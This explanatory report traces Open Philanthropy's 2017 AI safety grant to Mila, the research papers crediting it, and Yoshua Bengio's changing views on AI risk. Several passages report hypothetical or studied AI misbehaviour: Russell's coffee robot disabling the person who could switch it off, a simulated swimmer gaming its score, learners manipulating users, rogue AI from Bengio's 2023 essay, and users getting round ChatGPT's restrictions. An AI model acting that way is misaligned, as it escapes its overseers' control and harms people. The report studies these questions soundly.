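# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Yoshua Bengio's Mila for AI safety research

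## What the funder's records say about the grant

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, recommended a grant of $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila. AI safety research is technical work on preventing harmful behaviour that AI systems' designers did not intend. Two thirds of the money was for Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, and his co-investigators. Bengio had publicly played down fears of dangerously intelligent machines in 2016, but by mid-2023 he was warning of catastrophe. Because the grant came between those dates, it raises the questions of what the money paid for and whether it had any part in his change of mind.

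### The people, the institutions and the field

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2019 he shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, calls the award computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize. The laboratory he started in 1993 grew into Mila, which in 2017 became a partnership between his university and McGill, also in Montreal.

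The grant also named two McGill professors, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. Pineau led Meta's fundamental AI research team from 2017 to 2025, according to *Joelle Pineau's webpage at McGill*. According to Gairdner's *Doina Precup*, Precup splits her time between McGill and Google DeepMind and works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and its founders work closely with Open Philanthropy. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy writes of "recommending" grants that Good Ventures lists among its own.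 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Nearly everything public about the terms of the 2017 grant comes from one document, Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017). In it, the funder called AI safety research "a relatively new area" and wrote that two of its main aims for the field were to increase the amount of high-quality technical work and the number of people well versed in both machine learning and the potential risks of advanced AI.

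Outstanding machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety were scarce. Open Philanthropy's 2017 write-up *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes its search for one who could assess MIRI, a nonprofit that works on reducing risks from advanced AI. The funder wanted someone whom both a close adviser and the wider field thought outstanding, and who was interested in AI safety and excited about MIRI's technical work. For some time it found nobody who fitted that description well enough. When one such person wrote a very positive review, Open Philanthropy counted it as a significant reason to give MIRI more money. Some of the difficulty was surely particular to MIRI, whose approach differed a good deal from other safety research. Still, the difficulty gave Open Philanthropy an obvious reason to want to fund Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning.

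### How the recipients set the size of the grant

Bengio told Open Philanthropy that he could productively use another $400,000 a year for AI safety research. The funder granted the full amount for four years, $1.6 million in all, to him and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal. Pineau and Precup estimated that they could use $200,000 a year between them, or $800,000 over the same four years.

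The researchers set the upper limit on the grant's size. Open Philanthropy thought Mila was "already fairly well-funded" and somewhat limited in what it could do with more money. The $400,000 therefore roughly reflects how much extra safety research Bengio thought his group could take on in 2017, but it is a poor guide to how much Open Philanthropy would have been willing to pay.

Two other grants help put the size of this one in context. In November 2016 Google (2016) announced C$4.5 million, or US$3.375 million, over three years for deep learning research at Mila, and Mila published the same figures. Google renewed an existing award to Bengio and made new ones to seven colleagues, including Pineau and Precup. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years to MIRI for general support.

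| Funder and recipient | Per year (US$) | Years | Total (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to Bengio and co-investigators, 2017 | 400,000 | 4 | 1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy to Pineau and Precup, 2017 | 200,000 | 4 | 0.8 million |
| Google to eight Mila professors, 2016 | 1.125 million | 3 | 3.375 million |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2017 | 1.25 million | 3 | 3.75 million |

All three professors Open Philanthropy named already had Google funding for deep learning when the safety grant arrived, which makes the grant's effect hard to isolate. A group with several funders can move students and computers between projects, and a budget alone does not show which work would not have happened without the extra $600,000 a year. Papers that credit the grant are better but imperfect evidence.

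More oddly, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about twice as much per year as it gave the three Montreal professors. It did not doubt the quality of the professors, but wrote that the balance of its technical advisers' opinions still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". MIRI seems to have received more because it needed more. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, while at Mila it was adding to funding that others already provided. The modest size of the Montreal grant therefore doesn't show that Open Philanthropy expected little from it.

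### A bet on people

Open Philanthropy mainly hoped the grant would get more talented people interested in AI safety. It believed that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent some time in Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or to companies. If some of them worked on safety while they were there, they would take that interest with them when they left. It thought Bengio was one of the best-placed potential grantees to build this "talent pipeline". The concentration of talent in his lab also made the funder more confident that the research would be good.

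Open Philanthropy also wanted the grant to help indirectly, by supporting programmes that could attract able students to AI safety, provide examples of safety work that drew on real machine learning expertise, and offer leadership to the broader machine learning community. It expected Bengio to become a valuable member of the safety research community and to encourage his lab to join in, and it imagined his students attending future workshops. The funder had met Bengio and several of his students during its outreach to machine learning researchers and formed a good impression of them. Its technical advisers spoke highly of Bengio's abilities, reputation and goals.

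Open Philanthropy's records do not list changing Bengio's mind among the grant's aims. The funder thought he already shared many of its views before the grant, reporting "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours." It also wrote that he was excited to be part of its funding in the area. At least one outsider saw the grant as the result of a shift in his views. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Mila gets a grant for AI safety research* called it "a pretty large change of mind" for him.

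This is some evidence against the simplest story, in which the money came first and the concern followed, but it is weaker than it looks. A funder explaining a grant has good reason to stress agreement, and Mila's staff reviewed the text before publication. "Overlap" is also vague, since two people can agree that safety research is worth doing and still differ enormously over how likely a catastrophe is or how soon it might come. Bengio's public statements from the same years are a better test of how far the agreement went.

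### Freedom, reservations and the test for renewal

Bengio proposed several research directions to Open Philanthropy, with some initial ideas about how to pursue them, but he could spend the money on whichever safety projects came to seem most promising. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas and to ask other people in AI safety, such as its technical advisers and other grantees, which kinds of work might help most. It saw value in keeping the options open because the field was so new.

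Some of the advisers had reservations about the proposed plan and offered "significant feedback" on it. Open Philanthropy was not especially worried, since it expected researchers in a young field to disagree about which research directions were promising. It thought parts of the agenda were quite likely to be valuable and had doubts about others. It also said it would expect to consider the grant worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed, which suggests that it hoped the plan would improve as he and his students talked to more people.

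The funder relied on conversation rather than a fixed plan. It intended to spend several days in Montreal in the first few months to meet Bengio's co-investigators. It would then talk with Bengio about his projects and results six months after the start and every year after that, and publish notes "if the conversation warrants it". It hoped to understand his research agenda better, and for him to understand its own view, by 2020, when it would decide whether to renew the grant.

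The renewal test had a positive and a negative side. Renewal was likely if two things held:

- Bengio's research was going well, in the assessment of the technical advisers and the impression of others in the field.
- He and the funder had reached a better mutual understanding of how the research was likely to be valuable.

Open Philanthropy was unlikely to renew the grant if Bengio was spending half or more of his $1.6 million on research directions it did not find particularly promising. This was a lenient condition, since he could have spent 40 per cent of the money on such work without breaching it. The funder set no target for papers, students or workshops, and it attached no similar condition to the $800,000 for Pineau and Precup.

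The leniency fits a bet on people, but it makes the grant harder to judge afterwards. A paper that credits the grant but has little to do with safety might be a failure by the funder's standard, or it might fall within the share of the money that the funder was prepared to see spent on other work.

### Where the records disagree or stop

*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, from Open Philanthropy's partner Good Ventures, gives May 2017 as the award date, while Open Philanthropy gives July 2017, the month it published its write-up. The decision probably came in May and the announcement in July. Good Ventures also described the purpose more broadly, as research "to improve the positive long-term impact of artificial intelligence on society", which could cover a great deal of ordinary machine learning. Below that description, though, Good Ventures repeated the narrower purpose of technical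 research on potential risks from advanced AI.

The end date is also unclear. Four years from mid-2017 would end in mid-2021, but Open Philanthropy wrote of "the conclusion of this grant in 2020". It may have been counting four annual payments, the first in 2017 and the last in 2020. If so, researchers could have been spending the last payment well into 2021, and it would not be surprising for a paper from that year to credit the grant.

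More seriously, Open Philanthropy never named the research directions Bengio had proposed, or said which ones it liked and which ones its advisers doubted. Without that information, nobody outside the conversation can apply the "half or more" condition.

The funder's public records consulted here contain no evidence that the check-ins took place or that the funder made a decision on renewal. In August 2025, the grant write-up still described both as future events. The check-ins may well have taken place without any notes being published, since the funder had promised notes only where a conversation seemed to warrant them.

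Open Philanthropy appears not to have renewed the grant in 2020. It listed two grants under the institute's old name, the one from 2017 and a much smaller one from November 2021 for a different kind of research. When it described the smaller grant, it wrote that the grant followed its July 2017 support and mentioned nothing in between. The list omits at least one later grant to Mila, though, so a renewal could be recorded under another name.

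We can only guess why Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant. Bengio may not have met the test, he may not have needed the money, or the funder's priorities may have changed. Google, whose awards had no safety purpose, did renew its funding, and Mila later announced a further $3.95 million from the company, to run until 2022.

### Later money for Mila and LawZero

The November 2021 grant was for a research project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, meaning whether an AI system could have experiences and whether its interests could matter morally for their own sake. Open Philanthropy's *Mila* lists the amount as C$295,900 ($237,931) for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. The Université de Montréal received a parallel grant of $210,552 for the same project, according to the copy of the funder's text in Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal*, bringing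 the total to about $448,000. Open Philanthropy filed the work under potential risks from advanced AI, although the project was about what people might owe to machines rather than how to keep machines from doing harm.

Open Philanthropy's other grants to Mila were closer to the purpose of the 2017 grant. It recommended $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Jacob Steinhardt was to lead the workshop and bring together experts on AI and on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Apparently in 2024, Open Philanthropy also gave Mila $2 million over two years "to support the institute's research on AI safety". That is $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 a year for the 2017 grant. If the 2024 date is right, the larger grant came after Bengio had begun to warn the public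 about catastrophe, so it can't have helped lead him to that view.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what he calls Scientist AI, meaning systems that learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, without goals of their own or the ability to act on them. LawZero (2025) named Open Philanthropy among the donors to its incubation phase, along with the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but did not give the individual amounts. In January 2026 Goldman still listed the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, among LawZero's backers.

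LawZero developed inside Mila, and the $2 million grant to Mila probably overlapped with that period, so some of that money may be the same as Open Philanthropy's support for LawZero. Neither organisation has made this connection in its announcements. Open Philanthropy was one of several donors. LawZero had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, as LawZero (2025) reported when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, and in September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio described the nonprofit as the result of a scientific direction he took up in 2023, at least two years after the last of the 2017 money was due.

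## Research papers that credit the money

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Mila seems to have published a list of what the 2017 grant produced. The next best evidence is the funding acknowledgements in research papers. In a check of eleven Mila and McGill papers from 2017 to 2021, three credited Open Philanthropy. All three came from McGill, where Pineau and Precup held a third of the money. None of the eleven links Bengio's $1.6 million to a particular piece of research, but they are a small sample of Mila's output, and other papers may well credit the grant.

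### What an acknowledgement can show

An acknowledgement shows that the researchers thought a funder had helped with a paper. It rarely includes the amount, and we can't tell from it whether they would have done the work anyway.

The three papers also thank Open Philanthropy without naming a grant. This hardly matters for work from 2017 and 2018, because the funder's other known research grants to Mila came in 2021 or later, but it would make a 2022 paper harder to link to a particular grant.

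A missing credit is also weak evidence, because researchers sometimes forget a funder and usually remove acknowledgements from the versions they submit for anonymous review. The grant may have supported some papers that don't mention it, but without a credit there is no good reason to count them.

### Safe Option-Critic

The clearest case is *Safe Option-Critic* (2018), in which Jain, Khetarpal and Precup thank Open Philanthropy "for funding this work". They name no other source of money, although they also thank Compute Canada for computing resources.

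Their subject is reinforcement learning, Precup's field. The return is the total reward an agent collects, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The 2018 paper deals with agents that learn options, which are skills lasting several steps, such as going to the market or cooking a dish. A single muscle twitch would be a primitive action. Precup had already helped develop an algorithm called option-critic that learns options from experience, and the paper adds a penalty for surprise to it.

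As the agent learns, it keeps an estimate of the return it can expect from each situation. After every step it compares that estimate with what happened. The gap is the temporal-difference error, δ:

$$\delta = \text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{value of the new situation} - \text{value of the old situation}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the experiments below. Once the estimates are right, the errors average out to zero, but they can still be large in both directions wherever rewards are erratic. Jain and colleagues define controllability, C, as minus the expected squared error. A perfectly predictable step scores 0 and an erratic one scores far below it. The agent then maximises

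$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s_0,\omega_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,\omega_0)\,\right], \qquad C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2\right]$$

where Q is the expected return from starting in situation s₀ with option ω₀, and ψ is a number the researcher picks. Setting ψ to 0 gives back the ordinary option-critic. "Controllability" is a slightly unfortunate name, since it measures how predictable the world is for the agent. It has nothing to do with whether people can control the agent.

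The paper's simplest test is a maze of four rooms with a patch of "frozen" squares. The reward for reaching the goal is 50. A normal square gives a reward of 0, and a frozen one gives a random reward between −15 and 15, which also averages 0. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, so the rewards on frozen squares have a variance of 30²/12 = 75. An ordinary learner treats both kinds of square the same and takes the shorter route.

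In an example with made-up route lengths, an agent starts beside the frozen patch and can reach the goal in 10 steps by crossing it or 14 by going round. The goal's discounted value is about 45.7 by the short route and 43.9 by the long one, so the ordinary learner crosses. The penalised learner loses 75ψ for a first step onto a frozen square and almost nothing for one onto a normal square. It goes round when 75ψ is more than the 1.8 difference between the routes, or when ψ is above about 0.024. At 0.05, the value that worked best in the paper's maze, the penalty is 3.75, so the learner goes round.

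In this formula the penalty applies only to the start of the path, and Jain and colleagues suggest extending it to the whole path. The penalty probably works across the maze anyway because each episode can begin on any square except the goal.

They trained agents with four options for 600 episodes and averaged the results over 200 trials. The penalised agents had steadier returns and visited the frozen squares less often. In 80 test trials the ordinary agents used both hallways about equally, while the penalised ones favoured the hallway without frozen squares. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a ψ of 0.25 also gave less variable returns and faster learning.

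The harder test used three Atari games. The table gives average scores over 100 games after 80 million frames of training, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.05 | ψ = 0.10 | ψ = 0.15 | ψ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,285 (757) | 2,481 (909) | 2,711 (599) | 2,056 (468) | 2,290 (855) |
| Amidar | 761 (204) | 569 (159) | 925 (212) | 781 (169) | 459 (108) |
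| Q\*bert | 16,881 (6,107) | 17,642 (3,347) | 14,490 (5,962) | 1,478 (962) | 298 (134) |

The best penalised agent beat the ordinary one in every game, by 19 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, 22 per cent in Amidar and about 5 per cent in Q\*bert, but no single value of ψ did so in all three. A ψ of 0.05 lowered the score in Amidar and 0.10 lowered it in Q\*bert, where 0.25 made the agent so cautious that it scored almost nothing. Picking the best of four penalised settings also gives the method some advantage by chance, although Jain and colleagues did tune the ordinary agent's exploration rate. The spread of scores, which the penalty is supposed to reduce, rose slightly for the best agent in Amidar.

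### Two papers from September 2017

The standard deviations in that table describe variation between games, not between separate training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), which also credits Open Philanthropy, explains why this is a problem. It found that an algorithm's results could vary widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" choices. Different teams' code for the same algorithm also gave very different results.

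In one simulated walking task, the first of two algorithms scored 44 per cent higher than the second, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 81 per cent lower to 112 per cent higher. The group, which included Pineau and Precup, recommended many runs with different seeds, proper significance tests and full reporting of settings and code. They also wanted researchers to show the learned behaviour, because scores can be misleading. In a swimming task, an agent could score about 130 by curling up and flailing without properly swimming.

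That example is close to a central worry in alignment, that a system will do well on a measure without doing what people wanted. But the paper is about sound experiments and mentions safety only in passing. Its contribution to method has lasted well, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) still cites it.

The third paper is *OptionGAN* (2017), which Pineau and Precup also co-wrote. It is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches an expert and infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The method learns several pairs of rewards and skills at once, so it can treat different parts of a task differently. In one test, the experts had learned to move under four abnormal strengths of gravity and the learner had to move under normal gravity. With four pairs, the learner scored 2,219 on a running task, compared with 1,296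 with one pair and 4,157 for the experts.

*OptionGAN* has a plausible link to alignment because it infers goals from behaviour, which is one possible answer to the difficulty of writing down what people want. But the experts it learned from were other trained programs, and the paper is mainly about transferring skills between tasks.

Both September papers credit the same four sources: the Canadian research funders NSERC and CIFAR, Open Philanthropy, and an Amazon programme that gives researchers cloud computing credits. Neither paper gives amounts, so nobody can say what share of either one the grant paid for.

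The grant is unlikely to have started either project, because the papers appeared only two months after Open Philanthropy announced it and four months after the award date that Good Ventures gives. The money may have arrived in time to pay for the last experiments or a student's summer work. The researchers had almost certainly begun the reproducibility work earlier, since Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017) had published a forerunner, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, in August. Its acknowledgements list colleagues and laboratories but no funder.

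### Likely candidates without a credit

The most obvious candidate is the direct successor to *Safe Option-Critic*, which Khetarpal and Precup also co-wrote. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) addresses the earlier paper's main limitation by replacing the penalty on the first step with one on the variance of the whole return. It calculates the variance from any point recursively, as the expected squared error of the next step plus γ² times the variance from there on.

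It also shows the trade-off between predictability and average score more clearly. Compared with a standard algorithm on three simulated movement tasks, the new method cut the variance of scores by 93, 39 and 24 per cent, but average scores fell by 12 to 16 per cent. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) builds on the same objective. The acknowledgements in the 2021 paper name only people, so the paper doesn't count as an output of the grant.

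The grant may also have supported David Krueger's papers. A commenter in the forum thread *Mila gets a grant for AI safety research* passed on a rumour that Krueger, one of Bengio's graduate students, was among the main people pushing for safety work at Mila. His *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) is closer to the grant's stated purpose than any of the three papers that credit the grant. It is about when a learning system will improve its score by changing the people or data around it.

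One of its tests is a game with two moves. Defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds one point to the next turn. A learner trained only to maximize its score on the present turn should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. Krueger's experiments then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and copies the more successful ones. The learners then often cooperated, because the outer layer of training favored a long-term payoff that the designers had meant to exclude.

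In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more. Regularly swapping learners between environments removed most of the effect in the simple tests. The acknowledgements list the safety teams at DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and several individuals, but no funder.

Krueger's *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) is about systems that fail when conditions change, such as an image classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them. The method penalises differences in error between training settings, which pushes the system towards features that work in all of them. On a test with coloured digits, where the colour became misleading after training, it got 68.7 per cent right, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary training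 and 50 per cent for guessing. The preprint has no acknowledgements before its references, but it links to an anonymised copy of the code and may be a version for anonymous review, so we can infer very little about its funding from their absence. The preprint of *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), a McGill paper with a section on safety, has no acknowledgements either.

Other papers name different funders:

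- *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), which Pineau co-wrote, is about agents that must obey limits while they learn. It credits only NSERC for funding.
- *Options of Interest* (2020), by Khetarpal, Precup and others, is about learning when each skill is useful. It credits NSERC and CIFAR.
- Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tried to tell cause from effect by how quickly a model adapts to a change. If each of two variables has ten possible values and only the cause changes, a model with the right causal direction has to relearn 9 numbers and one with the wrong direction has to relearn 99. This paper also credits other funders.

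Khetarpal and Precup thanked Open Philanthropy in a 2018 paper on safe options but not in *Options of Interest*, a 2020 paper on options in general. That suggests they credited the funder selectively, which makes the 2018 acknowledgement a little more informative.

### How well the work fits the grant's purpose

Jain and colleagues define safety as preventing undesirable behaviour, in particular as reducing visits to undesirable states while an agent learns. This is a sensible aim for a robot or a factory controller, but Open Philanthropy gave the money for research on potential risks from advanced AI. Many worries about advanced AI concern capable systems that pursue the wrong goal or that people can no longer correct, and a penalty on surprise does little to address either problem.

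Suppose a frozen square always gave a reward of exactly −15. Once the agent had learned this, the square would have no variance and would carry no penalty. Only the ordinary reward would keep the agent away, so the method still depends on the designers choosing the right reward. If they chose wrongly, the agent could do perfectly predictable harm without any added penalty. A very capable agent might improve its controllability score by taking control of its surroundings, since that would make them less surprising. The agent also has to step on frozen squares to learn that they are erratic, and an agent cannot learn to avoid an irreversible catastrophe that way.

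Even so, the work is a reasonable use of a grant that let the researchers choose their own projects in a young field. *Safe Option-Critic* is some evidence that they used this freedom to engage with the wider work on AI safety. Its introduction discusses badly specified rewards, corrupted reward signals and the Asilomar principles, 23 principles for AI that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. Students who start with a small, testable version of safety may go on to harder ones, and reliable experiments are useful whatever the field turns out to need.

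This case is weaker in claiming that the grant drew people towards safety who would otherwise have worked on something else. Precup had co-written a paper on exploration and risk in 2005, and the idea of controllability comes from work she published with Clement Gehring in 2013. The grant probably helped her group continue and extend an existing interest, and perhaps connect it with the newer literature on AI safety. That is worth something, but less than turning a laboratory towards a new problem. It is also little evidence of what Bengio's share of the money achieved.

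## What Bengio said at the time, 2016 to 2023

If the 2017 grant helped change Bengio's mind, what he said while he had the money might show some sign of it. Those statements are also better evidence than later memories, because people often recall a change of mind as neater than it was. They concern three separate questions: how far off human-level AI is, whether people could lose control of it, and what society should do in the meantime. For several years, Bengio was relaxed about one of these questions and alarmed about another.

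### Before the grant

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) interviewed Bengio for MIT Technology Review. Under the headline, the magazine wrote that people who worry about dangerously intelligent machines misunderstand the state of computer science, but Bengio's own answers were more careful.

He gave no date for human-level AI but thought some people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress. He also said that to understand language, a machine would have to read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. In 2016 he thought this was still far off, but by 2023 chatbots could do it fairly well.

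Knight asked whether AI could start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that researchers did not build AI that way "these days", and that their systems learned slowly from millions of examples and improved only in very specialised ways. His argument applied to the methods of 2016 and did not address what later methods might do. He agreed that people ought to discuss AI's eventual consequences, but misuse worried him more than computers taking over. His examples were military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses, and he wanted society to work out a collective response.

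In the forum thread *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one participant counted Bengio among the researchers who publicly doubted that AI would soon threaten human extinction. Another pointed out that Bengio and LeCun thought advanced AI was a long way off but approved of people thinking about it. The second reading fits the interview better.

A year later Bengio went to the conference that produced the Asilomar principles. Conn (2017) interviewed him about it for the Future of Life Institute in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*. When Conn suggested that he hadn't been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference, Bengio answered "True". He added that the meeting had been very useful "in the context of doing this grant", and for understanding a community he hadn't really known.

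He did not name the grant. Open Philanthropy's is the most likely candidate, since it was for AI safety research and Good Ventures dates the award to that May, but this is an inference from the timing. If this is right, "doing this grant" probably meant preparing the proposal, and the prospect of money was bringing Bengio closer to safety researchers before any of it arrived. Based on the interview, the "significant overlap" that Open Philanthropy reported in July also seems fairly recent, although Bengio was agreeing with an interviewer's suggestion rather than raising the point himself.

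He said nothing to Conn about when human-level AI might arrive. He had clearly become more interested in how to control AI. The discussions of safe AI had left a strong impression on him, and he found the technical proposals of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, "pretty inspiring". He distinguished AI that doesn't do what people meant from people who use AI unethically, and thought the conference attendees had given the second problem too little attention.

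Bengio signed the principles but disagreed with some of the wording, including a call for highly autonomous systems whose alignment with human values can be "assured". He thought the word was perhaps too strong, because some human values are innate, and both machine learning and philosophy might fail to capture them fully. He would have preferred a promise to do our best. Someone who thought a misaligned system might kill everyone would be unlikely to accept that, so Bengio seems to have understood that alignment was difficult some years before he thought failure could be catastrophic.

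### While the grant was running

The strongest evidence that the grant did not quickly change Bengio's mind comes from 2018. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, asked him about warnings that a superintelligent AI might improve itself repeatedly and threaten human existence. Bengio said he was not concerned, though it was fine for some people to study the question. He said such scenarios did not fit the way researchers built AI, and while things might be different in a few decades, for now they were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He also thought these fears might be distracting people from problems that governments could act on immediately.

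The two men also discussed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, so the interview took place at least eight months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant. Bengio was therefore leading a project on the potential risks of advanced AI while dismissing the best-known of those risks. People can sensibly study a danger they think remote, but he and Open Philanthropy can't have agreed on how seriously to take this one.

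He told Ford that it was "useless to guess a date" for human-level AI, beyond saying that it would not come in the next few years. He said that researchers climbed one hill only to see another behind it, and that nobody knew how many there were. In June 2019 he gave something closer to a range in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI* (Takahashi, 2019), saying "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years," which puts the lower end at 2029. So although Bengio was calm about losing control of AI, he was not at all confident that human-level AI was far away.

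What frightened him in these years was what people would do with AI:

- He opposed killer robots but accepted weapons that would shoot them down. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried* reproduces part of a November 2018 interview in which he also rejected the idea of an AI race between countries and warned that AI research tends to concentrate power, money and talent.
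- In January 2019 he told the journal Nature that the most worrying work was going on out of sight, in military laboratories, security organisations and companies that served governments or the police. According to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019), he thought self-regulation would not work.
- He told Takahashi that the biggest risk was to democracy and the stability of society. He wanted international coordination, but thought the United Nations too weak to provide it, partly because a single country could block a treaty.

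In March 2019 The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* reported that Bengio had called the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine with human emotions turns on its creator, "ridiculous" and said that people were projecting their own psychology onto machines. Though a good reply to the film, this is a poor answer to most AI safety researchers, whose arguments do not depend on machines having emotions. He publicly discussed one of those arguments that autumn.

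### The debate with LeCun and Russell

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of a Facebook discussion. The discussion had taken place by 10 October 2019, when The Next Web quoted from it in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots*. It began when LeCun shared an article in which he and Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate.

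Russell replied with a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to stay switched on and gain power. Imagine a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If there is, say, a 1 per cent chance that the person intervenes before the coffee arrives, the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time if it leaves the person alone and 100 per cent of the time if it presses the button. Because only the coffee is rewarded, the best policy is to press the button however small the chance of intervention, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

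LeCun answered that designers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards. He said that if the safeguards somehow failed, people could build a second machine specialised to neutralise the first, and the second would win if it had similar computing power.

Bengio pressed LeCun to answer Russell and then summarised both sides. He thought the main disagreement was over whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He wrote that it was not clear they could, though it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to in the future. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success while Russell was not. If failure meant human extinction, the remaining 0.1 per cent would amount to an expected loss of nearly 8 million lives, based on a 2019 world population of roughly 7.7 billion.

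LeCun proposed that an equally powerful AI could set the objectives of a dangerous one, much as one network judges another's output in a generative adversarial network. Bengio, who had helped invent that method, replied that such judges tend to be biased and that training against a fixed one does not work.

Bengio went further on loss of control than he had with Ford. He thought AI systems might one day foil people's attempts to give them harmless objectives. This probably wouldn't happen soon, in his view, but he found it hard "to completely deny that possibility". He also expected more powerful systems to make mistakes more damaging and leave less time to correct them. He wanted more alignment research, and limits on how much power any person, company or AI could hold. But he still sided with LeCun against the Terminator stories in the media. He also worried that a single foolish or greedy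 person might release a dangerous system even if researchers knew how to build safe ones.

The two answers may not show a change of mind, although this one sounds quite different from "science fiction". Ford had asked about runaway self-improvement, while Russell was arguing about badly chosen objectives. Bengio was also acting as an informal moderator, which would have encouraged him to be fair to both sides. Still, by the third year of the grant he was treating loss of control as an open research problem. Russell had already impressed him at Asilomar, before the money arrived, and that may explain Bengio's interest as much as anything the grant paid for.

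None of the statements discussed here dates from between October 2019 and early 2023, so they can't show whether Bengio's concern grew steadily over that period or arose suddenly at the end.

### The letters and the essay of 2023

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next day Pringle (2023) reported that he felt "lost" because of the direction AI was taking.

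Signatures are a rough guide to belief, as Bengio had shown in 2017 by signing principles he partly disagreed with. His essay from the same month is much more informative. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. By autonomous he meant that it sets and pursues its own goals, perhaps as steps towards goals that people gave it. The argument then has two hypotheses and three claims:

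1. Hypothesis 1: human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. To deny this, one would have to think that intelligence needs something supernatural or that it depends on the material that does the computing.
2. Hypothesis 2: a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could copy itself, pool what all the copies had learned, and read far more than any human.
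3. Claim 1: if both hypotheses are true, people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously. Reinforcement learning already produces systems that pursue goals, though less capable ones.
4. Claim 2: such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. An AI with instructions to fix climate change might design a virus to kill much of the population, because nobody had defined harm clearly enough.
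5. Claim 3: people could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles for building superintelligence, since they do not know how to guarantee alignment.

The conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because Claim 2 follows almost directly from the definitions, as Bengio acknowledged, and Claim 3 is only that somebody *could* build such a system. He also said that no AI of this kind existed yet. To show a serious danger, he needed reasons to think that somebody would build one, and he described two main ways this might happen.

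The first is malice. Once the method is public, a few people with the skills and the desire to kill on a huge scale would be enough. Bengio thought such people were rare and usually lacked the means, but cheaper hardware and open-source models could change that. Users had got round ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release.

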